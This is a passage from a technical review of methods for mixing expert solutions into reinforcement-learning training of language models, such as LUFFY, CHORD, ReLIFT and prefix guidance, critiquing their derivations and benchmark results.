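| 7 of 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all seven of the model's attempts fail, it learns nothing from ordinary GRPO, but LUFFY pushes it towards the expert solution and away from each failure. The push towards the expert solution shrinks as more attempts succeed and vanishes when they all do. Yan and colleagues describe this as a natural shift from imitation to exploration, with the model's own attempts taking priority once some of them succeed. The advantages alone don't give those attempts priority, since a correct attempt gets exactly the same advantage as the expert solution.

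Sharing a baseline with the expert solution doesn't bias what the model learns from its own attempts. The expert's reward is always 1, so it only adds a constant 1/8 to the baseline. In expectation, the seven attempts still give the true policy gradient, multiplied by 7/8 because each attempt's own reward makes up an eighth of its baseline. Any bias must therefore come from the expert solution itself. In preliminary runs, adding expert solutions without correction caused a large drop in performance, so Yan and colleagues weighted each expert token by an importance ratio. They call this method mixed-policy GRPO.

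### Setting the expert's probability to 1

The ratio for an expert token should be the trained model's probability for that token divided by R1's. Yan and colleagues set R1's probability to 1 for every token, which saves computation. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* gives two other practical reasons for this choice. Different models may split text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to compare, and setting the probability to 1 lets a trainer use existing collections of solutions as they are.

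The "ratio" is now just $p_t$, the model's own probability for the expert's next token given the expert's text so far. With advantage $A^\ast$, the expert's contribution to the gradient is

$$A^\ast\sum_t p_t\,\nabla\log p_t = A^\ast\,\nabla\sum_t p_t$$

Training therefore increases the sum of the model's probabilities for the expert's tokens, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the same solution would increase the sum of its log-probabilities for them.

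Yan and colleagues also omit the clip for expert tokens. The clip would have no effect on these tokens, because a probability can't exceed 1 and the upper limit is 1.2.

The LUFFY paper argues that its derivation holds for any well-defined source distribution, so setting each token's source probability to 1 keeps the guarantees. A source that gives every token of the recorded solution a probability of 1 is well defined, since it writes that solution every time. But it violates the support condition, so its samples supply only one term of the true gradient. The correct weight for that term is the product of all the $p_t$, which is practically zero for a solution of several thousand tokens. LUFFY instead weights each token by its own $p_t$, so it doesn't estimate even that term correctly.

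The argument is no stronger if we treat R1 as a random source, which it is. Suppose R1 gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the trained model gives it 0.1. The correct token ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, but LUFFY uses 0.1. Even R1's recorded probabilities wouldn't be quite right, because Yan and colleagues kept only correct solutions of at most 8,192 tokens, which changes the distribution.

So the claim of unbiasedness fails, and LUFFY is more accurately described as ordinary RL plus an imitation term. That term is stronger when the model fails more often, since the expert's average advantage is $7(1-s)/8$ if an attempt succeeds with probability $s$. The term disappears for a model that solves every problem, so LUFFY meets Cao and colleagues' minimal requirement that training should leave an optimal policy unchanged. Until then, the term moves the model towards R1's text whether or not the true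 gradient points there.

### The convergence theorem

Yan and colleagues also prove a convergence bound for mixed-policy GRPO, assuming a smooth objective, bounded gradients and importance weights between a lower limit $\underline{w}$ and an upper limit $\overline{w}$. The smallest expected squared gradient over $K$ steps is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\overline{w}/(\underline{w}K)}$. Training should therefore approach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

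Setting the expert's probability to 1 guarantees the upper limit, since no weight can then exceed 1, but the lower limit can fail because LUFFY doesn't clip the expert's weights. If the model gives one expert token a probability of one in a million, the bound becomes a thousand times looser than with equal weights.

The proof has a more serious problem, which would remain even with clipping. It multiplies each sample's gradient by that sample's weight, then averages the results as if the weights were unrelated to the samples. Suppose a model has one parameter and two training samples. One sample pulls the parameter towards +1 and the other towards −1, each with a force proportional to the parameter's distance from that value. The average objective is highest at 0. If the samples have weights of 0.1 and 1, respectively, training settles near −0.82, where the gradient of the average objective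 is not zero. Correct importance ratios avoid this because they exactly offset how often the source produces each sample, but LUFFY's ratios are not correct.

Even a valid theorem of this kind would guarantee little, because a model that almost never solves a problem is already close to a stationary point. The abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference still includes a claim of a guaranteed convergence rate, but the evidence for Yan and colleagues' method comes from its experiments.

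### Entropy collapse and policy shaping

Mixed-policy GRPO learned quickly at first, then stalled and ended up level with ordinary RL. The model's entropy also fell much faster than in ordinary RL, so it soon stopped trying alternatives.

Yan and colleagues trace this to the weight $p_t$. An expert token that the model already considers likely gets a large weight, while an unfamiliar one gets almost none, even though the unfamiliar tokens may contain the reasoning that the model lacks. This also explains the loss of entropy, because mixed-policy GRPO mostly reinforces tokens that are already likely. Raising a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 narrows the model's choice at that point, whereas raising one from 0.01 to 0.3 usually widens it, because the token that was previously most likely loses probability.

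Their remedy, policy shaping, replaces $p$ in the objective with

$$f(p)=\frac{p}{p+\gamma},\qquad \gamma=0.1$$

With shaping, raising an expert token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 improves the objective by 0.41, about as much as raising it from 0.1 to 0.9, which adds 0.40. Without shaping, these changes would add 0.09 and 0.80.

The weight on $\nabla\log p$ changes from $p$ to

$$p\,f'(p)=\frac{\gamma p}{(p+\gamma)^2}$$

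| Model's probability for the expert's token | Supervised fine-tuning | Mixed-policy GRPO | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The shaped weight peaks at 0.25, when the model's probability equals $\gamma$. The change is larger than it appears in the table, because a token's log-probability responds less to its logit as the token nears certainty. With this included, mixed-policy GRPO pushes the logit of a token at probability 0.9 about nine times as hard as that of a token at 0.01, and shaping reverses this ratio.

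The weights also show why the model's own attempts come to outweigh the expert solution. Their tokens have a weight of about 1, while an expert token never gets more than 0.25. When four of the model's attempts succeed, each token in those attempts gets a push of 0.375, and each expert token gets at most 0.094. When all seven of the model's attempts fail, each of their tokens gets −0.125, while an expert token that the model gives a probability of 0.01 gets 0.072 with shaping and 0.009 without. These are pushes per token, so a long expert solution still has more total influence than a short one.

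Shaping only partly solves the problem of unfamiliar tokens. When $p$ is far below $\gamma$, the weight is roughly $p/\gamma$, which is ten times the unshaped weight but still goes to zero with $p$. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), which adapts models to specialised domains through RL alone, calls this effect gradient starvation. (Nie and colleagues use the same name for groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.) *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) argues against using the ratio because a small one shrinks the expert's gradient no matter how large its advantage is. That paper is about teaching models new facts, where the important tokens are often very unlikely under the model. Its method, Golden-GRPO, removes the ratio and multiplies an ordinary supervised gradient by the expert's advantage.

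However, ignoring very unlikely tokens may sometimes help. Some of them carry an important step, but others only reflect R1's habits of phrasing, and supervised fine-tuning gives both full weight. *Reason in the Words You Speak* (2026) paraphrases the teacher's reasoning into text closer to the model's own before training on it. The paper studies questions about videos. It keeps the clip on the teacher's tokens, and it found that clipping suppressed updates on important reasoning tokens.

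Yan and colleagues also argue informally that shaping reduces the variance of the weights, assuming that the ratios average 1 and can be arbitrarily large. This argument doesn't apply to the method they ran, which sets the expert's probability to 1. No ratio can then exceed 1, so the average could be 1 only if the model already reproduced the expert solution with certainty.

### Results on mathematics and other subjects

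The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba that had already been trained on a lot of mathematical text. Yan and colleagues started from a public collection of 94,000 problems with R1 solutions and removed solutions that were wrong or too long, which left 45,000 problems. They trained for 500 steps with no KL penalty and a small entropy bonus. The ordinary RL run sampled eight attempts per problem, so both methods had groups of eight.

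The models were tested on six mathematics benchmarks and three others: ARC-c (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). The table gives average scores in percent.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Ordinary RL | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on R1 solutions | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| RL with a separate supervised loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
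| Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

The abstract of the NeurIPS version reports gains over previous methods of 6.4 points in mathematics and 6.2 in other subjects. The first is the lead over Oat-Zero, which scored 43.7, and the second is the lead over OpenReasoner-Zero, which scored 51.6. Other teams had trained both models on different problems. Yan and colleagues' own run of ordinary RL on the same data is the fairer test of what the expert solutions add. Compared with that run, the gains are 4.6 points in mathematics and 0.5 in other subjects.

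LUFFY's gains over ordinary RL in mathematics were uneven. It scored 10.4 points higher on OlympiadBench and 7.8 higher on the 2025 AIME, an American high-school contest, but 1.8 lower on Minerva. Outside mathematics, it barely improved on ordinary RL, scoring slightly lower on ARC-c and GPQA and 3.7 points higher on MMLU-Pro. Supervised fine-tuning on the same R1 solutions scored about ten points below ordinary RL on these non-mathematical subjects, a loss that LUFFY avoided.

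A longer LUFFY run of 860 steps scored 50.4 in mathematics and 61.8 in other subjects. The score in other subjects rose by four points, mostly because GPQA improved from 39.9 to 49.0. Yan and colleagues chose 860 steps to match the computing time of supervised fine-tuning followed by RL, a comparison that later researchers re-tested. They report no equally long run of ordinary RL, so the four-point gain may come from longer training alone.

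Some figures differ between versions of the paper. One preprint gives an average of 49.6 and a gain of 7.0 in its abstract and opening figures, but 50.1 and 6.4 in its results. The difference probably arose because the team rescored every model with a more accurate checker in May 2025, as recorded in the code repository, *LUFFY* (2025). The repository lists 50.1 and 57.8, consistent with the gains in the NeurIPS abstract. The preprint's text also reports a lead of 16.1 points outside mathematics over supervised fine-tuning followed by RL, but the scores in its table, 57.8 and 44.8, differ by 13.0.

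### What produced the gain

Yan and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately. Mixed-policy GRPO without shaping averaged 44.4 in mathematics, a point below ordinary RL, so adding expert solutions did not help on its own. Shaping raised the average to 47.8.

The remaining 2.3 points came from removing the clip on the model's own attempts. The trainer samples attempts for 128 problems and updates on 64 at a time, so the policy has changed by the second update. Clipping happened more often with expert solutions in the group than in ordinary RL, and Yan and colleagues feared it was limiting learning. Neither change helped ordinary RL, which scored 42.0 with shaping and 44.9 without the clip, so the gain seems to need both the expert solutions and the two changes. Removing the clip may be less safe with older samples, since Yao and colleagues saw training collapse when they removed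 both the clip and the ratios.

The result depends on $\gamma$. Yan and colleagues tried five values from 0.05 to 0.5, and the score fell noticeably on either side of 0.1. The score at 0.1 is 50.1, the same as the main result, so they appear to have compared the settings on the same benchmarks they use to judge the method. This would favor LUFFY somewhat over methods with less tuning. *Reuse your FLOPs* later used LUFFY as a baseline and also chose 0.1, after trying 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2.

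Their significance test resamples the results to check whether a lead could be due to chance, but it can't show how much the scores would change if someone repeated the training.

Early in training, LUFFY's responses grew longer, towards the length of R1's, and its reward fell below that of ordinary RL. The reward then recovered and exceeded ordinary RL's. Entropy stayed higher than in ordinary RL, where it was close to zero after about 200 steps. On the benchmarks, LUFFY's responses averaged 2,832 tokens, while those of the model trained by supervised fine-tuning averaged 4,646.

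Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that LUFFY copies selectively, but another of their results suggests that it copies a great deal. They compared each model's answers to 1,000 new problems with R1's, using BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences on a scale of 0 to 100. Ordinary RL scored 8.8, LUFFY 44.8 and supervised fine-tuning 57.5. When they made sampling more random, pass@8 rose for both LUFFY and ordinary RL but fell for supervised fine-tuning. LUFFY therefore still benefited from varied attempts, but it did not clearly improve on ordinary RL.

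Copying this much may hold the model back later in training. *HuatuoGPT-3* warns of "teacher-distribution anchoring", in which teacher solutions limit the model once they show it nothing beyond what it can already do. LUFFY's shared baseline only partly prevents this. If the model solves a problem in four of seven attempts, with shorter solutions than R1's, the expert solution still has an advantage of +3/8, so training continues to push the model towards the longer solution.

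### Weaker models and harder problems

LUFFY also beat ordinary RL on three other models, raising the average mathematics score from 30.0 to 38.0 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 35.2 to 40.7 on Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B and from 9.6 to 13.2 on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result is still below the 17.1 that Meta's instruction-tuned version scored without further training.

The most direct test of whether an expert solution can help a model that fails on its own also used Llama. Yan and colleagues made two training sets, using the length of R1's correct solution as a rough measure of difficulty. The easy set had 7,300 problems that R1 solved within about 2,000 tokens, and the hard set had 25,400 that it solved within about 4,000. Ordinary RL worked on the easy set, but its training reward fell to zero on the hard set. LUFFY's reward rose steadily on both.

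All-failure groups would explain why ordinary RL failed, but the entropy bonus may have made the failure worse. With no KL penalty, the bonus was the only term in the training objective that still affected the model in those groups, and it pushes the model towards more random text. Yan and colleagues didn't test this, so some of LUFFY's advantage on the hard set may come from a poor setting in the ordinary RL run.

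The hard-set result is also a training curve rather than a score on new problems. Llama's benchmark scores come from models trained on the easy set, where ordinary RL also worked. The experiment therefore shows that one expert solution per group can sustain learning when the model's own attempts almost always fail, but it doesn't show how much of that learning carries over to other problems.

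## Is it better to train on expert solutions with a separate supervised loss?

A trainer can give the expert solution its own loss instead of adding the solution to the GRPO group. The trainer then applies ordinary GRPO to the model's attempts and supervised fine-tuning to the expert solution, and either adds the two losses or alternates between them.

### The combined objective

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, write the sum as

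$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=(1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta)+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\operatorname{mean}_t\,\log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the model's probability for the expert's token $t$, given the expert's text before it. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}$. The weight $\mu$ sets how strongly imitation counts against reward: 0 gives ordinary RL and 1 gives pure imitation. A trainer who alternates between the two kinds of update is switching $\mu$ between 0 and 1.

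With a separate supervised loss, the expert solution no longer affects the group average, so in an all-failure group the combined objective only pushes the model towards the expert, while LUFFY also pushes it away from its own failures. When every attempt succeeds, LUFFY's expert advantage is zero, but the supervised loss still pulls the model towards the expert solution as long as $\mu$ is positive. With a constant $\mu$, the combined objective therefore fails Cao and colleagues' minimal requirement that training leave an optimal policy unchanged.

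Suppose a model always solves a problem in 700 tokens, and the expert's correct solution takes 6,000. Both solutions get a reward of 1, so GRPO doesn't favor either. Any positive $\mu$ then moves the model towards the longer solution, and a smaller $\mu$ only slows the change.

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, are more optimistic about combining the losses. They start from a single objective, maximising reward minus a penalty for distance from the expert's distribution, and show that its gradient is an RL term plus a supervised term. They conclude that the two losses don't intrinsically conflict. The derivation is correct, but any two losses can be added to make a single objective, and their gradients can still point in opposite directions on a particular problem.

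### CHORD and the "shift-readapt-overfit" pattern

Zhang and colleagues designed their method, CHORD, for models that already have a settled way of answering. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, on DeepSeek-R1's solutions with supervised fine-tuning alone. The model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell during the first few passes through the data, rose above its starting level, and then slipped a little. They call this pattern "shift-readapt-overfit".

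They explain the initial drop partly by exposure bias. During fine-tuning the model continues the expert's text, but at test time it has to continue its own. A model that has partly learned R1's style writes openings that match neither its old style nor R1's, and it hasn't been trained to continue them. Accuracy recovers once the model can write whole solutions in R1's style. In the last phase, the model overfits to a limited set of solutions, which also makes its responses less varied and gives RL fewer distinct responses to learn from.

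CHORD's first remedy is to lower $\mu$ during training. In the mathematics runs, $\mu$ fell from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps and then stayed there, so the supervised loss started with nine times the weight of the RL loss and ended with about a nineteenth of it. Constant values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 all did worse than this schedule, and even the smallest gave no significant improvement over ordinary RL. Yan and colleagues' run with a separate supervised loss did worse than ordinary RL, so separating the losses is evidently not enough by itself.

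The schedule doesn't remove the initial disruption, since the reward still fell before it recovered. The model also copied R1's verbosity. Its mathematics responses grew from 659 tokens to 6,081, close to R1's average of 6,132. Ordinary RL produced responses of 1,423 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also tried tying $\mu$ to the model's performance, by setting it to a threshold minus the average reward, or to zero if that difference was negative. On a tool-use benchmark, the model scored 78.1% with a threshold of 0.5, slightly above the 77.6% it scored with the fixed schedule. With a threshold of 0.7, it scored 75.6%, below the 77.1% from ordinary RL, so this version needs tuning too.

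### CHORD's token weight

The second remedy multiplies each expert token's gradient by

$$\phi(p_t)=p_t(1-p_t)$$

A token with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 0.0099, one with probability 0.5 gets 0.25, and one with probability 0.99 gets 0.0099. CHORD therefore gives the most weight to tokens of intermediate probability. It gives very little to unlikely tokens, which would disrupt the model's existing behavior, or to tokens the model already predicts with near certainty.

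For very unlikely tokens, $\phi$ is almost equal to $p$, the weight used in mixed-policy GRPO, which is LUFFY without shaping. CHORD therefore learns no more from R1's most surprising tokens than mixed-policy GRPO does. The two differ mainly for likely tokens. At a probability of 0.99, mixed-policy GRPO gives a weight of 0.99, a hundred times CHORD's. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, weighting expert tokens by $p$ made entropy collapse and weighting them all equally made it rise sharply, while $\phi$ avoided both. This fits Yan and colleagues' explanation that the collapse comes from reinforcing already likely tokens. However, keeping the weight $p$ and dropping every token with a probability above 0.4 worked less well than $\phi$, scoring 75.9% on tool use against 78.5%.

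With the token weight, CHORD no longer needs a schedule for $\mu$, and Zhang and colleagues fix it at 0.1. Since $\phi$ never exceeds 0.25, the weight on any expert token is at most 0.025. The run with a constant $\mu$ of 0.02 and no token weight barely improved on ordinary RL, so the benefit seems to depend on which tokens get the weight, not just on the smaller overall weight.

The main mathematics experiment used 5,000 expert solutions and 20,000 other problems for RL. The tool-use experiment trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 500 expert examples and tested it on BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

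| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| LUFFY | 52.8 | 16.6 | 14.3 | 44.0 | 76.1 |
| CHORD, falling $\mu$ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 77.6 |
| CHORD, constant $\mu$ with $\phi$ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

Both versions of CHORD did much better in mathematics than ordinary RL. The token weight helped most clearly on MMLU-Pro, where the version with only a schedule did worse than ordinary RL and adding the token weight raised the score by almost 13 points. The token weight also kept mathematics responses to 2,444 tokens. The gains were small on tool use, where short answers work well.

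LUFFY trained on 20,000 problems here, less than half as many as in its own paper. The smaller training set probably doesn't explain its lower scores, because the original LUFFY run on this model scored only 50.9, 17.7 and 14.8 on the three mathematics contests.

### Should training emphasise unlikely tokens or play them down?

LUFFY's shaping function and Golden-GRPO take the opposite view and give unlikely tokens more weight, because those tokens may hold what the model lacks.

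Zhang and colleagues tested an extreme form of this idea, focal loss, which weights tokens by $(1-p)^\gamma$ and so favors the least likely ones. Training became unstable. The AMC score fell to 34.4%, compared with 55.0% for ordinary RL and 59.7% for $\phi$ in the same shorter runs, and tool use fell to 73.4%.

This is good evidence against focal loss but weak evidence against LUFFY. Focal loss gives a token with probability 0.01 nearly full weight, while LUFFY's shaping gives it a weight of only about 0.08. LUFFY's main experiments, in which shaping helped, also started from a base model with no settled style of answering, while CHORD's started from instruction-tuned models, which already had a style that training could disrupt.

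Low probability may also be a poor sign that training on a token will do harm. A token can have a probability of 0.01 because the model spreads its probability over a hundred continuations, or because it puts 98% on a different one. CHORD treats these cases alike. Another variant in the same paper trained only on the 5% of expert tokens where the model's entropy was highest, and gave them full weight however unlikely the expert's choice was. It averaged 29.9% over the three mathematics contests, against 29.3% for $\phi$, but did slightly worse on tool use. The gap is too small to rank the two methods, but the result suggests that training on unlikely tokens is fairly safe where the model is already uncertain, which would mean that the damage comes from overriding its confident predictions.

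The choice of expert matters too. When Zhang and colleagues replaced R1 with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a weaker model whose style is closer to the student's, the schedule-only version of CHORD improved from 77.6% to 78.1% on tool use. The version with the token weight $\phi$ hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.3%. We would expect this if $\phi$ mainly protects against differences in style, but again the changes in score are small.

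### Using the expert only where the model fails

A trainer can also limit imitation by problem rather than by token. *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 120 steps of RL with 120 steps of supervised fine-tuning on R1's solutions. RL did better on problems that the starting model usually solved. Supervised fine-tuning did better on problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts, but it also made the model fail some problems it could previously solve.

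The ReLIFT method therefore runs ordinary RL and sets aside the expert solution to any problem on which all the model's attempts fail. Once these solutions fill a batch, it takes one supervised step on them. These supervised steps are frequent early in training and become rarer as the model improves. ReLIFT used about 8,600 expert solutions and 416 GPU-hours, compared with 46,000 solutions and 584 GPU-hours for LUFFY.

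Lv and colleagues' Hybrid Post-Training makes the same decision within each update. If the model's success rate on a problem is at or below a threshold, the problem contributes only a supervised loss, and otherwise only an RL loss. For Qwen models the threshold is zero successes in eight attempts. Switching off RL at that threshold loses no training signal, because a group of all failed attempts has no RL gradient. For the weaker Llama-3.1-8B the threshold is two in eight, so the method gives up some usable RL signal in exchange for more imitation.

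HAPO, from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization*, describes its gate as inspired by Thompson sampling. That is a way of choosing between uncertain options by keeping a probability distribution over each one's success rate and acting on a random draw from it. HAPO keeps the distribution but uses its mean instead of a draw. After $S$ successes in $N$ attempts, starting from a uniform prior, the mean is

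$$c=\frac{1+S}{2+N}$$

With eight attempts, $c$ is 0.1 after no successes and 0.2 after one. The default threshold is 0.15, so the gate opens exactly when all eight attempts fail, and the expert solution then replaces one of the failures. The threshold falls during training. At an epoch chosen in advance, it drops below 0.1, the minimum value of $c$, and the gate stays closed from then on. The default Bayesian rule is therefore equivalent to using the expert solution on all-failure groups until a fixed epoch.

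On-policy distillation is another way to use all-failure groups. The student writes the response and a teacher model scores each token, giving it the advantage $\log\pi^\ast(y_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$, where $\pi^\ast$ is the teacher. Tokens get a positive advantage when the teacher assigns them a higher probability than the student does. The samples are the student's own, so this part has no distribution shift. *Distill Where You Fail* (Han, Xiao et al., 2026) applies distillation only to all-failure groups and weights it by the teacher's success rate on the problem. Its method, RSTG, also adds a supervised loss on one of the teacher's correct solutions. Without this loss, most of the advantages are negative, because the teacher tends to assign low probability to the student's wording, and they steer the student away from some tokens more than they steer it toward better ones.

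*SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an expert solution on every problem, whether or not the model can already solve it. The solution appears both in a LUFFY-style group and in a separate supervised loss with weight $0.5\,e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the policy's entropy. The weight is 0.5 when the model is certain and about 0.18 when $H$ is 1, so an uncertain model imitates less. The model's own successes get a weight of $0.1\,e^{H}$, which shrinks as entropy falls and so slows the model's move towards repetitive output.

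The table gives each method's average score in percent. The benchmarks differ between papers, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method | When it uses the expert | Starting model | Ordinary RL | LUFFY | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLIFT | After collecting a batch of failed problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.9 | 50.9 | 52.6 |
| Hybrid Post-Training | Success rate at or below a threshold | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.1 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
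| HAPO added to LUFFY | All attempts fail, until a set epoch | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.4 | 35.7 | 36.6 |
| RSTG | All attempts fail | Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct | 51.6 | – | 55.4 |
| SRFT | Always, less when entropy is high | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 55.5 | 59.5 |

Hybrid Post-Training also beat LUFFY on smaller and weaker models, by 41.9 to 34.7 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and by 18.2 to 13.2 on Llama-3.1-8B. It had the highest pass@1024 of the methods compared on three sets of contest problems, so its accuracy didn't come from narrowing the range of problems it could solve given many attempts. It uses plain supervised fine-tuning, which gives unlikely tokens full weight. This apparently does little harm to a base model when the imitation is confined to problems the model fails.

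### Which of these gains hold up

The best-supported idea is to use expert solutions only when the model's own attempts fail. Wu and colleagues tested this directly on TRAPO, another method that mixes expert solutions into training, with a 3-billion-parameter model. TRAPO alone averaged 24.9%. Replacing the worst attempt with an expert solution in every group lowered this to 23.8%, while doing so only in all-failure groups raised it to 28.9%. Ma and colleagues similarly found that a supervised step after every RL step made training collapse, and that imitating solutions to randomly chosen problems outside the hardest group gave lower accuracy and longer responses than ReLIFT. HAPO's gate also improved SRFT by 4.5 points and TRAPO by 2.7 on the 7-billion-parameter model. These methods weight expert tokens differently, so the gain from choosing when to use expert solutions doesn't depend on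 one particular loss.

Each of HAPO's figures comes from a single run, and Wu and colleagues advise treating differences of about a point on individual benchmarks as noise. LUFFY's gain of 0.9 points is an average, but it is still weak evidence. The 28.9% for TRAPO, which also appears among HAPO's main results, comes from a run without the falling threshold; with the threshold, the score was 27.6%.

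The falling threshold is meant to keep training stable. In a longer run without it, entropy exploded after about 100 steps and the share of groups with an expert solution rose towards 100%. Using imitation when the model fails probably makes such a collapse worse, because a deteriorating model fails more often and so gets even more imitation.

SRFT has the highest score in the table, but that score has the weakest support. Lv and colleagues wrote their own version of SRFT because the official code wasn't public. On the five benchmarks they share with the original paper, their SRFT averages 49.9%, almost ten points below the original result. Their LUFFY averages 55.3% on the same benchmarks, very close to the 55.5% that Fu and colleagues report. SRFT also scored below LUFFY in Wu and colleagues' runs on both model sizes. The original paper itself gives two slightly different averages for SRFT,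 59.5% in its main results and 59.1% elsewhere.

SRFT's own tests also don't show that entropy is the right way to set the supervised weight. Fixing the weight at 1 lowered performance by about four points, but the entropy-based weight never exceeds 0.5, so this change at least doubled the amount of imitation. A constant weight of 0.3 might have done as well as the adaptive one.

ReLIFT's advantage over ordinary RL in mathematics was smaller when Han and colleagues tested it on three instruction-tuned models. It changed the average mathematics score by +1.0, +0.1 and −0.2 points, compared with +5.7 over all six benchmarks in the original paper. It did much better on programming, with gains of 0.6, 9.2 and 10.1 points. The original comparison with RL plus a constant supervised loss is also doubtful, because that baseline's row in the results table repeats all six response lengths and three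 of the six accuracies from the row for supervised fine-tuning alone. This looks like a copying error.

Han and colleagues' ablation tests the components of distillation on failed groups. Adding distillation to GRPO on every problem lowered the mathematics average from 51.6% to 50.7%, and restricting it to all-failure groups brought the average back to 51.4%. Weighting by the teacher's success rate raised it to 52.7%, and keeping only the tokens where the student was uncertain or the teacher strongly disagreed raised it to 53.2%. This filter favours disagreement, unlike CHORD's token weight, but the student wrote these tokens itself, so they are rarely as far from its own distribution as R1's tokens are. The largest single gain, to 55.4%, came from the supervised loss on the teacher's correct solutions.

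## How much of a known solution should the model be given before it continues alone?

Expert solutions help most on problems the model can't solve, but on those problems the expert's text is often very unlike anything the model would write. Prefix guidance gives the model only the opening of the expert solution, called the prefix, and lets it sample the rest. This is ordinary RL when the prefix is empty and imitation when it is the whole solution.

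Giving the model a prefix of a long solution leaves it fewer steps to get wrong. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *BREAD*, treat a solution as $T$ steps, each of which the model gets right with probability $\epsilon$. The model then solves the whole problem with probability $\epsilon^T$, or $\epsilon^\tau$ if the expert supplies all except the last $\tau$ steps. For example, with ten steps and $\epsilon = 0.3$ (invented numbers), the model succeeds about once in 170,000 attempts on its own, but 9% of the time if the expert supplies the first eight steps.

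Real problems are less regular. *Reuse your FLOPs* plots accuracy on five hard problems against prefix length. Accuracy stays near zero until the prefix includes a key idea, such as the lemma the solution depends on, and then jumps.

### Training on the prefix or only on the continuation

The finished attempt has two authors. If $h$ is the prefix and $z$ the model's continuation, the log-probability of the attempt under the original question $x$ is

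$$\log\pi_\theta(h,z\mid x)=\log\pi_\theta(h\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x,h)$$

Updating on both terms makes the model more likely to open with $h$ and to finish correctly from there. The alternative is to mask the prefix by setting its gradient to zero, which leaves only the second term. Masking avoids the usual off-policy problems because the model sampled every remaining token in the same context in which the update scores it. But the update then never directly raises the chance of opening with $h$, and the model will have to write the opening itself when it is in use.

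Prefix-RFT (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*) trains on both the prefix and the continuation. In each group, one attempt starts with a prefix from DeepSeek-R1 and the others have no prefix. All attempts share a baseline, and the prefix tokens get the same advantage as the continuation. Training therefore strongly raises the probability of a prefix that leads to the only success in its group. LUFFY's expert solutions always score 1, but a Prefix-RFT continuation can fail. If it fails while other attempts succeed, training makes the prefix less likely, even when the prefix is correct.

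The importance ratio for a prefix token compares the current model with the copy that sampled the batch, as it does for ordinary tokens. It starts at 1, so even a very unlikely token keeps its full weight. Huang and colleagues found that these tokens could produce much larger gradients than the model's own, so they update only the prefix tokens where the model's entropy is highest. They also keep all prefixes close to a fixed maximum length early in training, then let the lengths range from that maximum down to almost nothing, so the model gradually writes more of the solution itself.

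Trained on LUFFY's data and from its main starting model, Prefix-RFT averaged 51.8% in mathematics, 1.7 points above LUFFY, and 58.4% on other subjects, 0.6 points above it. The baseline scores are identical to those Yan and colleagues published, so they probably come from the same runs. Huang and colleagues themselves call the two methods comparable. UFT, a related method that applies a small supervised loss to the prefix and an RL loss to the continuation, averaged 44.2% in mathematics, below ordinary RL.

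### Choosing where to cut

BREAD, POPE and PrefixRL all leave the prefix out of the loss, but they choose it in different ways.

BREAD adjusts how much of an expert solution the model receives during training. It first samples a group of attempts without any of the solution. If too few succeed, it gives the model the first half of the solution and samples a new group. It lengthens this prefix if all the new attempts fail and shortens it if all succeed. The search ends when the success rate falls within a preset range, and the model then trains on that group. The prefix length thus adapts to the problem and the model's current ability, but each step of the search requires another group of attempts.

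Even so, Zhang and colleagues report using about 75% less training compute than ordinary GRPO. BREAD matched or beat supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO while using about 20% of the tokens in the expert solutions. The researchers had good reason to avoid plain imitation, which made their small models worse. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,000 hard questions with solutions from Google's Gemini lowered its accuracy on GPQA from 25.8% to 17.7%. With DeepSeek-R1's longer solutions, accuracy fell to 12.1%.

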